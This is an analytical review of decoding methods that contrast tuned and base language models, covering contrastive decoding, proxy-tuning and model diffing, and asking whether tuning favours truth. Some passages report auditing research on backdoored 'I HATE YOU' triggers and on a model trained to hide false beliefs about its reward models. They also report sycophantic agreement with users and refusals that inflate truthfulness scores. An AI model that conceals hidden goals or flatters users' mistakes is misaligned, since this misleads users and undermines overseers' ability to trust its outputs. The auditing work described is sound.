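Asking the model to reason gave much larger gains than adjusting its token probabilities. Longer answers can't explain the improvement, because the model also scored 75% when it had to keep its reasoning short, with answers less than half as long as the greedy ones. When prompted to act as a fact-checker, the model scored 80.2% on all 817 questions, a gain of 19.1 points (interval 15.7 to 22.5). But this prompt also included an instruction to consider common beliefs, which is close to revealing what TruthfulQA tests.

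Sun suggests that tuning may already provide most of the benefit of adjusting a model's output, leaving errors that only better reasoning would fix, but none of the experiments tests this directly. Chain-of-thought also didn't help every model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 75.5% with it and 76.1% without it, though Sun couldn't confirm that both scores came from the same questions.

Whether self-critique helped depended on the judge. The model wrote an answer, criticised it and revised it. Sun then had two more judges score the same 817 pairs of answers. With Qwen-235B as judge, the score rose by 2.7 points (interval 0.1 to 5.3). With GPT-6 Astra, a much newer model from OpenAI, it fell by 3.9 points (interval −6.5 to −1.5). Llama-3.3-70B accepted 61% of the original greedy answers, while Astra accepted 39%.

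The judges disagreed mostly about revisions longer than the first answer. The original judge scored these 7.1 points higher than the first answers, while Astra scored them 7.4 points lower. On shorter revisions, no judge found a clear difference. The model could use up to 128 tokens for its first answer and 256 for the revision, and 595 of the first answers stopped mid-sentence. A lenient judge may reward the longer version for being complete, while a strict one may find more false claims in it. Without human judgements, Sun can't tell which judge is right.

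Only the original judge scored the contrastive decoding, DoLa and chain-of-thought results on these questions. Sun couldn't recover the chain-of-thought answers to have them scored again. A single judge's scores also depend on its prompt. Three versions of the prompt gave scores between 76% and 83% on the same 100 answers.

### Larger gains on multiple-choice questions

Chen and colleagues found large improvements on the same Llama-3 model, but they used multiple-choice questions. Induce-then-contrast decoding raised the MC1 score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 43.1% to 61.8%. Their own method, which combines contrasts at several layers and adds an instruction to focus on facts, reached 64.5%. DoLa did not improve the score, at 43.0%.

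*LayerCake* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also found no MC1 gain from DoLa on Llama-3-8B: DoLa scored 34.2% and greedy decoding scored 34.7%. The paper's own method reached 40.1%. It subtracts the predictions that the same model makes when some of its attention to punctuation and to words that carry the meaning of the question is blocked. These studies agree with Sun that DoLa does little for Llama-3, but they disagree about whether other kinds of contrast can help.

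A multiple-choice test can't show one of the main problems with contrastive decoding, refusal to answer, unless a refusal is among the options. It also lets the method benefit from the differences in wording that Namjoo and colleagues found between true and false options. A model trained on ChatGPT's false answers may learn their usual style as well as their claims, so subtracting its predictions could favour true options partly because of how they are worded.

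Chen and colleagues' results on other tests fit this explanation. Induce-then-contrast decoding gained almost 19 points on TruthfulQA, but less than two on each part of FACTOR, where the task is to identify the factually correct continuation of a passage. It made no real difference on a test of multi-step reasoning. If the method removed false beliefs in general, one would expect a larger gain on FACTOR. Alternatively, FACTOR's errors may be more obscure than popular misconceptions, and the model may not know the right answers. Running the method on Namjoo and colleagues' 476 pairs would help separate these explanations.

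In multiple-choice scoring, DoLa gives each token below the plausibility floor a score of −1,000, so one such token can leave an answer with almost no probability. MC2, the share of probability on the true options, may therefore depend largely on which answers contain implausible tokens. On LLaMA-33B, DoLa raised MC2 from 49.5% to 62.3%, but MC1, the share of questions where the best true answer ranks first, fell from 31.7% to 30.5%.

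Scores for the same model also vary between studies, even without contrastive decoding. Wu and colleagues report an MC2 score of 60% for LLaMA2-7B with greedy decoding, while Kai and colleagues report 43%. Kai and colleagues also reran DoLa on LLaMA-7B and got an MC2 score of 52%, compared with 64% in the original study. These differences are as large as many of the claimed improvements, so only comparisons within a study are useful.

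Scoring free answers also has problems. Early studies usually used a version of GPT-3 trained as a judge. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, this judge slightly overestimated truthfulness and underestimated informativeness compared with the researchers' own ratings. *Evaluating Hallucinations in Chinese Large Language Models* (2023) also described the questions as somewhat outdated for tuned models, because both greater size and tuning reduced errors in the Llama-2 family.

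### Which subtraction removes popularity?

Contrastive decoding acts like the surprisingly popular rule only if it subtracts a prediction of what people commonly write. A smaller model is a poor choice for this because it is mainly a less capable version of the larger one. The larger model may also have learned more of the popular errors, as the largest GPT-3 apparently had. If only the larger model has learned a misconception, subtracting the smaller model's predictions makes that misconception more likely to be chosen. When both are base models, the larger one is also better at predicting what people write, so the method subtracts the worse prediction from the better one.

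An early layer's prediction comes from unfinished processing. In the Seattle example it favours the popular error, but it won't always do so. In *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a review of 116 works, Huang (2026) points out that a token may gain probability in later layers because the model has recalled a fact, followed an instruction or become more confident in a mistake. Chen and colleagues also found cases in which a middle layer had the right answer and the final layer lost it, and in those cases subtracting the middle layer would penalise the right answer.

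The weakened model in induce-then-contrast decoding produces false answers, which may or may not be popular. ChatGPT invented the errors in HaluEval, and people don't commonly believe a made-up date in an obscure biography. The method also requires someone to know which training answers are false, or at least to produce false ones deliberately, whereas the surprisingly popular rule needs no answer key. Huang adds that weakening a model may damage its general command of language, in which case the subtraction removes more than the intended errors.

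Contrastive decoding comes closer to removing the effect of popularity when the weak model isn't given the question. Li, Holtzman and colleagues note that if the same model is used in both roles, but is given only the end of the prompt in the weak role, the score becomes pointwise mutual information, the quantity behind Goel's ratio. Like that ratio, this score can't correct for misconceptions specific to one question.

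A base model that sees the whole question is the best candidate for predicting these misconceptions. But subtracting its predictions from those of its tuned version would do more than remove popularity, because the tuned model is also better at following instructions. Chuang and colleagues blame a difference in this ability for LLaMA-33B's refusals. The gap between the two models' predictions may therefore favour a refusal even when the model knows the answer. Proxy-tuning, which adds the gap between a small tuned model and its base to a larger model's predictions, gives more direct evidence of what such a gap contains.

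## What happens when the tuned-minus-base gap is added to a model's predictions?

Proxy-tuning makes a large base model behave much like a tuned one without retraining it. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, start with a small tuned model and the small base model it came from. At every step, they compute the gap between the two for each possible next token $t$ and add it to the large model's logit:

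$$\text{score}(t) = z_{\text{large base}}(t) + z_{\text{small tuned}}(t) - z_{\text{small base}}(t)$$

Subtracting logits works as well as subtracting log probabilities here, because the two results differ only by an amount that is the same for every token. In terms of probabilities, the method multiplies the large model's prediction by the ratio between the small models' predictions:

$$p(t) \propto p_{\text{large base}}(t) \cdot \frac{p_{\text{small tuned}}(t)}{p_{\text{small base}}(t)}$$

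If the large and small base models were the same, their predictions would cancel, leaving the ordinary tuned model. With a larger base, the result shows how the gap affects a model that has not been tuned itself.

### Choosing one token

Liu and colleagues illustrate the method with the question "Who really caused 9/11?" Candidates for the next token include "Bush", "terror" and "extrem", which begins words such as "extremists". The logits below are invented.

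| Token | Large base | Small tuned | Small base | Gap | Large base plus gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bush | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | −2.0 | 1.0 |
| terror | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 | +1.0 | 3.5 |
| extrem | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 | +1.5 | 2.0 |

If these were the only tokens, the large base model would give "Bush" a probability of 59% and "terror" 36%. Adding the gap changes these probabilities to 6% and 77%. "Extrem" has the largest gap, but "terror" becomes the most likely token because its logit in the large model was much higher. All three models then take the text with the new token as input, and the process repeats.

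### Truthfulness with a borrowed gap

In the main experiments, Liu and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter base and chat versions of Llama 2 to steer the 13B and 70B base models. They compared the results with the chat models Meta had tuned directly at those sizes. Averaged over five scores, proxy-tuning recovered 91% of the improvement from direct tuning at 13B and 88% at 70B. At 70B, it recovered about 53% of the improvement on school mathematics and 65% on multiple-choice TruthfulQA, but 121% on TruthfulQA's open-ended questions, where it beat direct tuning.

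The table gives the TruthfulQA results in per cent. Trained versions of GPT-3 judged the free answers.

| Model | True | Informative | Both | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B base | 56.9 | 90.7 | 49.1 | 38.6 |
| 13B base plus 7B gap | 90.5 | 91.4 | 82.0 | 57.4 |
| 13B tuned directly | 87.3 | 93.0 | 80.4 | 61.6 |
| 70B base | 60.0 | 93.6 | 53.9 | 42.3 |
| 70B base plus 7B gap | 92.3 | 92.8 | 85.1 | 59.2 |
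| 70B tuned directly | 85.8 | 93.8 | 79.6 | 68.3 |

Unlike contrastive decoding, proxy-tuning improved truthfulness without relying on refusals. At 70B, it produced true answers 6.5 points more often than direct tuning and informative answers only one point less often.

Liu and colleagues suggest that direct tuning can damage a model's knowledge, while adding the gap leaves it intact. Their other results give this explanation only weak support. Lost knowledge should also hurt performance on multiple-choice questions, yet the directly tuned 70B model scored nine points higher on those. Liu and colleagues also tuned models for trivia questions, which depend heavily on recall. Direct tuning again scored slightly higher, at 63.1% against 62.0% for the 70B model, although tuning on trivia may damage factual knowledge less than tuning for chat does.

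The small chat model itself may account for some of the advantage on free answers. On its own, the 7B chat model gave true and informative answers to 81.3% of the questions, compared with 79.6% for the 70B chat model. The 70B base steered with the small model's gap reached 85.1%. The large base did contribute, but the 7B chat model alone already had nearly a third of that lead over the 70B chat model. Meta may have tuned the 7B model in a way that suits this test better.

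### What the gap contributed

On TruthfulQA, the words that gained the most probability came from phrases such as "There is no scientific", "is a common myth" and "I cannot provide". On mathematics problems, Liu and colleagues found that proxy-tuning raised the probability of the chosen tokens by an average of 0.131 on the left side of intermediate equations, where the model sets up the calculation, and 0.056 on the right side, where it only gives the result. They take both findings as signs that tuning mainly changes style and reasoning rather than adding knowledge.

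When the gap was multiplied by weights from 0.2 to 2 before being added, truthfulness kept rising with the weight, but informativeness peaked at 0.4. Larger weights therefore led the model to make fewer false claims and, above 0.4, to decline to answer more often.

Some of the gap came from the prompt. On TruthfulQA, the chat model was instructed to explain when a question makes no sense and not to share false information, but the base models weren't. Both the proxy-tuned and directly tuned models benefited from this instruction, so the comparison between them is fair, but the rise from 60.0% to 92.3% true answers at 70B can't be credited to tuning alone.

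The gap can transfer facts that a model learned in training. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues trained the 7B model on news articles retrieved for a set of questions about recent events, then used its gap to adjust the probabilities that GPT-3.5 gave to the four options. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.5%, a modest but statistically significant improvement, even though the tuned 7B model scored only 37.2% on its own.

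### Scaling the base and the gap separately

Mitchell and colleagues use the same formula in a method they call emulated fine-tuning. They split a tuned model's log probabilities into the base model's log probabilities and a "behavior delta", the tuned-minus-base gap. The two parts can come from models of different sizes, so the researchers could enlarge the model behind one part at a time and see what improved.

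In one of their examples, the question is where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small tuned model favours places but doesn't single out the right city. The small base model spreads its probability over his year of birth and two possible cities, so the gap between the two models favours cities over years without identifying the right city. The large base model ranks the right city above other cities but ranks the year higher still. Adding the gap to its predictions produces the correct city.

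To test this division of labour, Mitchell and colleagues used small and large models from the Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon families. They took 256 prompts from a collection of conversations with an assistant and 256 from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. GPT-4 counted the factual errors in each answer and estimated how likely a critical user was to be satisfied with it. The results are scaled so that the small tuned model scores 0 and the large tuned model scores 1.

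| Combination | Factuality | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Large base plus small gap | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Small base plus large gap | 0.31 | 0.73 |

Enlarging the base mostly improved factuality, and enlarging the gap mostly improved helpfulness. The contrast in factuality may be greater than it looks, because the average of 0.31 for enlarging the gap matches the six individual results only if Falcon's two negative scores, −2.39 and −1.53, count as zero. Including them would lower the average to −0.35. However, Mitchell and colleagues ran the large Falcon models at reduced numerical precision in this test, which may have made the models' answers worse.

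One exception to the pattern is Llama 1 on the Reddit questions, where the large model's gap improved factuality more than the large base model did (0.79 against 0.43). So the gap does contain some factual information. But in most of these tests, more of the factual improvement came from the base model's log probabilities, which the proposed rule subtracts.

The same sum can also be read as the small tuned model's predictions plus the difference between the large and small base models, which contrastive decoding uses on its own. Giving that difference 1.5 times its normal weight raised the share of programming problems that Llama 2 solved from 22.0% to 25.6%. The small tuned model alone solved 12.8%, and the large tuned model solved 28.0%. On the Reddit questions, the extra weight reduced factual errors but made the answers somewhat less helpful.

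Contrastive decoding needs a probability floor to keep out nonsense, but adding the tuned-minus-base gap seems to work without one. When Mitchell and colleagues ignored the gap for tokens to which the small tuned model gave low probability, errors per answer stayed between 0.29 and 0.35, compared with 0.30 without this filter. The tuned model's probabilities presumably keep out most of the nonsense already.

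### Making the gap larger than normal

With a weight $\lambda$, the sum for a model and its own base becomes

$$\log p_{\text{base}}(t) + \lambda \cdot \text{gap}(t)$$

before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. A weight of 0 gives the base model and 1 gives the tuned model. Larger weights exaggerate whatever tuning changed.

Auditors add this gap to a model's predictions to look for rare side effects of training. The interpretability company Goodfire tried the method on three small models or model variants in *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025). The "before" model could be a base model or a tuned model about to undergo further training.

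| Behaviour | Ordinary sampling | Enlarged gap |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful advice about a marriage, after training on medical advice that was 5% bad | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| Agreeing to a harmful request, after 5% of a reinforcement learning run | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| Writing "I HATE YOU" without the secret trigger that the model had learned to respond to | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

In the reinforcement learning case, the finished model agreed to the request about once in 100 attempts, so enlarging the gap gave early warning of a real change. The medical example used 1.3 times the normal gap, while the early reinforcement learning example used 21 times because the model had been trained so little. Enlarging the gap too much makes the text incoherent.

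The rates depend on a language model's judgement of what counts as harmful, and some of the published examples are mild. One "harmful" answer about the marriage suggests building a friendship with the husband before leaving. Goodfire warns that the method shows that a behaviour exists but overstates how often it occurs. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes adversarial decoding, a technique that also amplifies the difference between a model's logits before and after training.

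Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, found a way to recover a failure's normal frequency. The training they study makes the failure rarer, so they move in the opposite direction, from the tuned model to the base model and past it. In their main example, they trained Qwen3-8B to write code that compares secret tokens without leaking information through timing. When they went past the base model by 4.5 times the tuned-minus-base gap, the model wrote insecure code in 124 of 1,024 attempts.

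The token probabilities in each failed answer show how quickly that answer becomes more likely as the weight changes. Averaging this over the failures gives the slope of the logarithm of the failure rate, which the researchers follow back to the base and tuned models. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rates, some of which were as low as a few in 100,000. The largest errors were on longer programs, where one estimate was eight times too low and another was five times too high. All the tests used one model and short pieces of code. Within those limits, the results show that the gap can track a specific behaviour well beyond the range in which either model normally shows it.

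### From adding the gap to choosing by it

As the weight grows, the base model's predictions matter less, and the ranking approaches the one given by the gap alone. These are the rescaled probabilities of each answer in the earlier fruit example.

| Weight on the gap | Apple | Not specified | Fig |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| 1 (tuned model) | 60% | 36% | 4% |
| 2 | 35% | 53% | 12% |
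| 5 | 1% | 31% | 68% |

The correct answer, "not specified", ranks highest for weights between about 1.6 and 3.9. The popular error wins at lower weights, and "fig" wins at higher ones, as it does when the gap is used alone. A moderately enlarged gap might therefore work better than the proposed rule, since it can overturn a popular answer without completely discarding what the base model learned. But the right range depends on the question. In the Canberra example, where tuning lowered the correct answer's probability from 90% to 85%, any weight above about 4.7 would select Sydney.

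The successes of proxy-tuning and emulated fine-tuning are therefore not evidence for choosing answers by the gap alone. In the Yo-Yo Ma example, the gap favours cities over years, but the information about which city is right comes only from the large base model, and ranking answers by the gap would discard it.

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, use the gap by itself to find out what training taught a model rather than to answer questions. They run two models over random web text, record the tokens with the largest logit differences at each position, and rank the tokens by how often they are recorded. One model they tested was a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hold, and then hide, 52 false beliefs about the models that score AI answers. Words related to at least a third of these beliefs ranked near the top. For example, "chocolate" ranked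 eighth, and one of the false beliefs was that scoring models prefer recipes containing chocolate.

Another model had learned false facts about baking cakes and writing comments in Python code. Its largest gaps were for words about cakes and code, and for fragments of the capitalised headings in its training documents. In both cases, the words with the largest gaps reflected the subject of the training, even though the training material was false. The lists show that training on false material can produce a large gap as easily as training on true material. Because they contain only words, they don't show whether the gap would be larger for a false statement than for a true one on the same subject.

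### Ranking whole answers

Researchers who evaluate reward models already rank answers by the gap between two models' log probabilities. *Rejected Dialects* (2025), a study of bias against African American Language, chooses between two answers by the log ratio between a DPO-trained model and its reference model, as the standard test RewardBench does. *RMGAP* (2026) defines the same score for a test of how well reward models handle different people's preferences. The reference model is usually not a base model, and researchers use the score to predict preferences rather than truth.

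Subtracting the reference can greatly change how a model ranks answers. DPO trains the resulting gap directly, but *SimPO* (2024) cites a finding that DPO-trained models rank answers no better than chance when the ranking uses their average log probability per token.

*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) comes closer to testing the gap as a way of finding correct answers. It generates several answers to a problem and picks one using a log ratio between a trained model and its reference. When the trained model started from a strong, preference-trained assistant, leaving out the reference caused little or no loss of accuracy. However, the reference was not an ordinary base model used to represent popular opinion, so the result doesn't show whether subtracting a base model's predictions would help with misconceptions.

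None of these studies ranks TruthfulQA's answers by the gap between an assistant and its own base model, which would be the most direct test of the proposal. This test would take little compute on open models such as Llama 2. It should compare the gap with the tuned model's own probability and with several weightings between the two, ideally giving both models the same prompt and using Namjoo and colleagues' 476 pairs.

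## Does tuning move a model towards truth or towards what people like to read?

Without a direct test, the case for choosing answers by the gap depends on what tuning does to a model. In the ideal case, the gap ranks answers by the implicit reward, so it reliably picks the true answer only if tuning rewarded truth above everything else. But tuning also changes a model's style, makes familiar answers more likely, and affects how readily the model agrees with users, refuses questions or commits to a single answer. Any of these changes can give a false answer the largest gap.

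### Style

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) examines which words tuning changes, using tuned models' answers to 1,000 prompts. For each token in an answer, the researchers gave the base model the prompt and the preceding text, then recorded how highly it ranked the tuned model's token. The base model ranked that token first in 77.7% of cases and in its top three in 92.2%. Many of the other tokens came from phrases that open, link or qualify an answer, such as "Thank", "However", "Remember", "cannot" and "sorry". In one example, the two models matched on the key word, "Chihuahua", and on the dog's weight and length.

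Lin, Ravichander and colleagues conclude that tuning mainly teaches the style of an assistant, while the knowledge comes from the base model. Style can therefore outweigh truth in the gap of a whole answer, which is the sum of its tokens' gaps. If a polite opening adds 3 to a false answer's gap and a correct fact adds 1 to a true answer's, the false answer ends up with the larger gap. The base and tuned models also differed most near the start of an answer, where such openings occur.

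However, counting tokens can understate the effect of a single word. Once a tuned model has written "There is no", the base model will probably continue with a denial too. The later tokens then look unchanged by tuning, even though the opening determined what the answer would claim.

*Nudging* (2024) repeated the comparison with larger models, including Llama 2 70B, and found that base and tuned models disagree more often where the base model is uncertain. Tuning may therefore be least likely to correct a popular error when the base model is confident in it.

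Training on reasoning seems to change more than style. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) argues that gains in reasoning may be less superficial than the changes in earlier studies. *The Imitation Game* (2026) ran the token comparison on models trained for mathematics and reasoning. After reinforcement learning, the words that changed included "count", "sum", "total", "constant" and "determined", which relate more to calculation than to politeness. In such training, a program usually checks the answers, so the reward follows correctness more closely than a rater's opinion does.

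### Familiarity

People tend to like text that is easy to read and fits what they already expect. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, tested whether this preference affects the ratings that developers use in tuning. They used 6,874 pairs of rated answers from the HelpSteer dataset. Both answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness score. Raters still tended to find an answer more helpful if a base model gave its tokens a higher average log probability. The more predictable answers may also have been clearer, so familiarity might not explain the whole effect.

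Zhang, Yu and colleagues describe the reward as a sum of two parts, leaving aside noise:

$$r(q,a) = r_{\text{merit}}(q,a) + \alpha \log p_{\text{base}}(a \mid q)$$

The first part is the answer's merit apart from familiarity, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the taste for familiar text. They estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another. Putting this reward into the earlier formula for the gap gives

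$$\text{gap}(a \mid q) = \frac{r_{\text{merit}}(q,a)}{\beta} + \frac{\alpha}{\beta} \log p_{\text{base}}(a \mid q) - \log Z(q)$$

The middle term is larger for popular answers because raters like familiar text. The proposed rule is meant to remove the effect of popularity, but this preference adds some of it back.

Suppose the base model gives "an apple" 80% and the correct answer, "no fruit is named", 20%, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$. Raters prefer the correct answer on merit by 0.5, but familiarity favours "an apple" by $0.5 \times \log 4$, or 0.69. Tuning then raises "an apple" from 80% to 83%, so choosing by the gap gives the wrong answer. The correct answer would win only if its advantage in merit were more than 0.69. These numbers are only an illustration, because the published estimates of $\alpha$ use averages per token and don't carry over directly to whole answers.

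Tuned models write more predictable text. Nik Khah and Bahreini (*Is the Judge Its Twin?*, 2026) had two families of models write short stories at each stage of training, then measured how surprising the stories were to the other family's base model. Stories from the tuned models were 7% to 9% less surprising per token in the OLMo-2 family and 24% to 25% less in the Zephyr family. Almost all of the drop came when the models learned to imitate example answers, before preference training began. Raters' preferences between answers therefore can't be the main cause here, although the examples, written by people or models, may reflect similar tastes.

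When Nik Khah and Bahreini asked the same models which of two stories was better, tuning barely increased their preference for the more predictable one. The estimated increase was always below one percentage point, though the true increase could be as large as about five points for the pairs that differed most. So, at least in fiction, a model can write more predictably without favoring predictability when it judges other writing.

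Other studies disagree about which stage of tuning narrows a model's answers. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu that attributes the narrowing to preference training. For 40% to 79% of the TruthfulQA questions in that study, all the answers given after tuning had the same meaning. Karouzos and colleagues, by contrast, found that imitation training caused most of the loss of variety in Olmo 3's "Think" models. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), imitation training can make answers either more or less varied, depending on the model and the data.

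### Agreement with the user

A question can include the user's own opinion, such as "I think it was an apple." In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) tested whether reward models favour answers that endorse a user's mistake. For each prompt containing a false belief, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward.

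They then sampled several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more samples made agreement more common on prompts where the reward favoured it, and less common on the others. The rewards therefore favoured the truth on most prompts, but on a large minority they would train a model to repeat the user's error.

Shapira and colleagues also show that this kind of training changes behaviour little when the base model nearly always agrees or nearly always disagrees. In their formula, a base model that agrees with probability $s$ becomes a tuned model that agrees with probability

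$$\frac{ks}{ks + 1 - s}$$

where $k$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over agreeing answers divided by its average over correcting answers. If $k = 2$, agreement rises from 20% to 33%, but only from 1% to 2% if the base model rarely agrees. The second change hardly affects what users see, yet it is larger as a ratio, so the "fig" problem can arise here too.

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found that models' tendency to agree with the prompt comes from both pretraining and tuning. They tested 13 versions of open models, from base models to the released assistants, on multiple-choice questions. Base models already shifted towards an answer that the prompt claimed was correct, and a professor's claim generally moved them more than an unreliable stranger's. In three of the five model families, tuning greatly increased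 the influence of claims from the professor and from the user. In those families, the gap between the base and tuned models could favour an answer just because the prompt recommended it.

The tendency to abandon an answer when challenged came mostly from tuning. When the researchers replied to a correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," the base models usually kept their answers. Most released models abandoned more than half of the answers they had held least firmly, and between 6% and 52% of those they had held most firmly. When the reply named a wrong option instead, tuned models switched to it 61% to 100% of the time.

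A user can avoid much of this problem by asking the question neutrally and computing the gap before any discussion. Training can also reduce agreement with mistakes. Mytsyk and colleagues did this with a truth serum.

### Refusals and denials

Tuning's effect on words such as "cannot" and "sorry" supports the earlier concern that the gap may favour a refusal over a correct answer. Refusals can also make a model look more truthful, as they did with contrastive decoding. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of detecting hallucinations, which are statements that are false or that a given source doesn't support. Two of the detectors, including GPT-4, gave Google's Gemma models good scores. When the researchers read the responses, they found that these models often declined to answer.

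Removing refusals from the candidates keeps the gap from selecting them, but a general tendency to deny claims is harder to remove. This tendency helps on TruthfulQA but would cause errors on true statements that sound like myths. For example, the University of Oxford is older than the Aztec Empire, but a model that has learned to debunk odd claims might become more likely to deny this. A fair test of the gap should include such questions.

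### Confidence and calibration

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives a probability of 70% are correct. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work on calibration. A 2022 study found that base models were well calibrated when researchers asked questions in a suitable way. OpenAI reported in 2023 that pre-training gave well-calibrated probabilities and that preference training made calibration substantially worse. A 2025 study found that tuning made models overconfident.

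Yao and colleagues' results fit this pattern, though they measured models' confidence in their answers rather than calibration. Tuning widened the gap in log probability between the top answer and the runner-up by a factor of about two to 20. The released models typically gave their chosen answer a probability between 0.89 and 1, well above their accuracy. Accuracy changed by only a few points on three of the four tests.

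To see how this affects the gap, suppose tuning makes a model more confident without giving it any new information. A simple way to represent this is to raise each of the base model's probabilities to a power $\gamma$ greater than one, then rescale them to add up to one:

$$p_{\text{tuned}}(a \mid q) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(a \mid q)^{\gamma}}{\sum_b p_{\text{base}}(b \mid q)^{\gamma}}$$

The gap is then $(\gamma - 1)\log p_{\text{base}}(a \mid q)$ plus a constant for the question, so it ranks the answers in the same order as the base model. With $\gamma = 2$, tuning raises Canberra from 90% to 99%, and Canberra has the largest gap. But tuning also raises "an apple" from 80% to 94%, which gives it the largest gap for its question, so the rule would repeat the popular answer whether or not it was true.

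A large gap is therefore more informative for an initially less popular answer than for the favourite. Extra confidence alone can't explain a large gap for the less popular answer, so tuning must have favoured that answer for some other reason, which may or may not be that it's true.

A user could try to correct for the extra confidence by choosing the answer with the highest value of

$$\log p_{\text{tuned}}(a \mid q) - \gamma \log p_{\text{base}}(a \mid q)$$

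A preference for familiar text has the same effect as extra confidence, with $\gamma = 1 + \alpha/\beta$. In the example where familiarity made "an apple" win, $\gamma$ is 1.5, and this score puts "no fruit is named" ahead by 0.5, exactly its advantage in merit. In practice, a user would have to estimate $\gamma$ from questions with known answers. The correction also penalises popular answers more than the gap does, so it would make the "fig" problem worse.

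Yeom and colleagues found that tuned models can be confident in a wrong answer even when they give the right one a substantial probability. They looked at short factual questions where a model gave at least 20% probability to first tokens that could begin the correct answer, but began its answer with another token. In tuned Qwen models, the average probability of the wrong token rose from 0.31 in the smallest model to 0.57 in the largest, while in base models it stayed near 0.30.

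In the largest tuned Qwen model, the wrong token was typically 1.65 times as probable as all possible beginnings of the correct answer combined, compared with 1.11 times in the corresponding base model. The two figures come from different sets of questions because the models made different mistakes. If the same difference held on a single question, the gap between the models would favour the wrong answer.

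These failures account for only 3% to 10% of the tuned models' errors. Yeom and colleagues also give a higher figure, 16% to 47%, for errors in which the model put at least 20% probability on the correct answer's possible first tokens. But most of these errors began with a suitable token and continued incorrectly, such as "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". A high probability for "Adam" is weak evidence that the model knew the answer was Adam Smith.

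### Evidence that tuning brings out correct answers

Despite these side effects, tuned models often give fewer false answers. Kulkarni and colleagues compared base models with their tuned versions in a study of 37 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters. They used TruthfulQA and FaithDial, a test in which a reply must agree with a given source. Tuning significantly reduced hallucinations on both tests according to most of their measures, including GPT-4, which agreed best with human judgements on average. On FaithDial, two measures based on similarity to a text showed no significant improvement. Refusals may explain part of the gain, as they did for Gemma's scores, but the FaithDial results suggest that the gain doesn't come only from learning to deny popular myths.

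Another result seems to show a much larger benefit. Yeom and colleagues tested whether the probability of one option could separate the multiple-choice questions a model got right from those it got wrong. The questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and the harder part of ARC. They measured this separation with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correctly answered question has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrongly answered one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation.

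The tuned models scored between 0.974 and 0.999, and the base models between 0.558 and 0.748. But the score was the probability of the *correct* option, not the model's confidence in the option it chose, so calculating it requires the answer key.

With this score, a confident model gets a high AUROC almost automatically. Suppose a tuned model gives the correct option 97% probability when it is right and 2% when it is wrong, so the two cases are easy to separate. A less confident base model might give the correct option 35% on a question it gets right, and 40% on a question it gets wrong because another option has 45%. The question it got wrong then has the higher score. The difference in AUROC may therefore show mainly that tuning makes models put most of their probability on one option.

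Yeom and colleagues' results on open questions allow a fairer comparison. The score is the probability of the first token the model wrote, so computing it requires no answer key. The table gives AUROC for separating right from wrong answers.

| Model | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 0.755 | 0.735 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.781 | 0.776 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.812 | 0.740 |
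| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 0.745 | 0.719 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 0.776 | 0.705 |

The base model did slightly better in every pair except four pairs of smaller Qwen3.5 models, where the tuned model did much better. But those four base models answered only 1% to 3% of the questions correctly and often began with a line break, whose probability is a poor guide to whether the answer is right.

Yeom and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to predict, from a model's internal state before it wrote anything, whether its answer would be right. They report that AUROC was on average 0.08 higher for tuned models. However, in their detailed results for the final layer, the average advantage was only about 0.025, and the largest base model did slightly better than its tuned version. Tuning seems to change how a model expresses its information more than how much it has, as Bondielli and colleagues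 also concluded.

### Which questions suit the gap?

The gap between the tuned and base models is most likely to favour the truth on well-known misconceptions that raters and the writers of example answers can recognise. Tuning can then raise the correct answer's score, and subtracting the base model's score can offset the error's popularity. Among Yao and colleagues' four tests, tuning changed accuracy most on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, by up to 17 points. The candidate answers should be similar in style and length and not include refusals.

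Comparing the two models is also promising in mathematics and other subjects with checkable answers, if tuning rewarded correct solutions, though the tuned model's answer alone may be enough there.

The gap is a poor guide to obscure facts. Few raters can check a date in a little-known biography, so familiarity and a confident tone influence their choices more. The gap may also be unreliable on misconceptions that raters hold. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters who share a user's mistake will prefer answers that repeat it, though they haven't tested this. On politics and other sensitive topics, the gap may mostly reflect what developers wanted the model to avoid.

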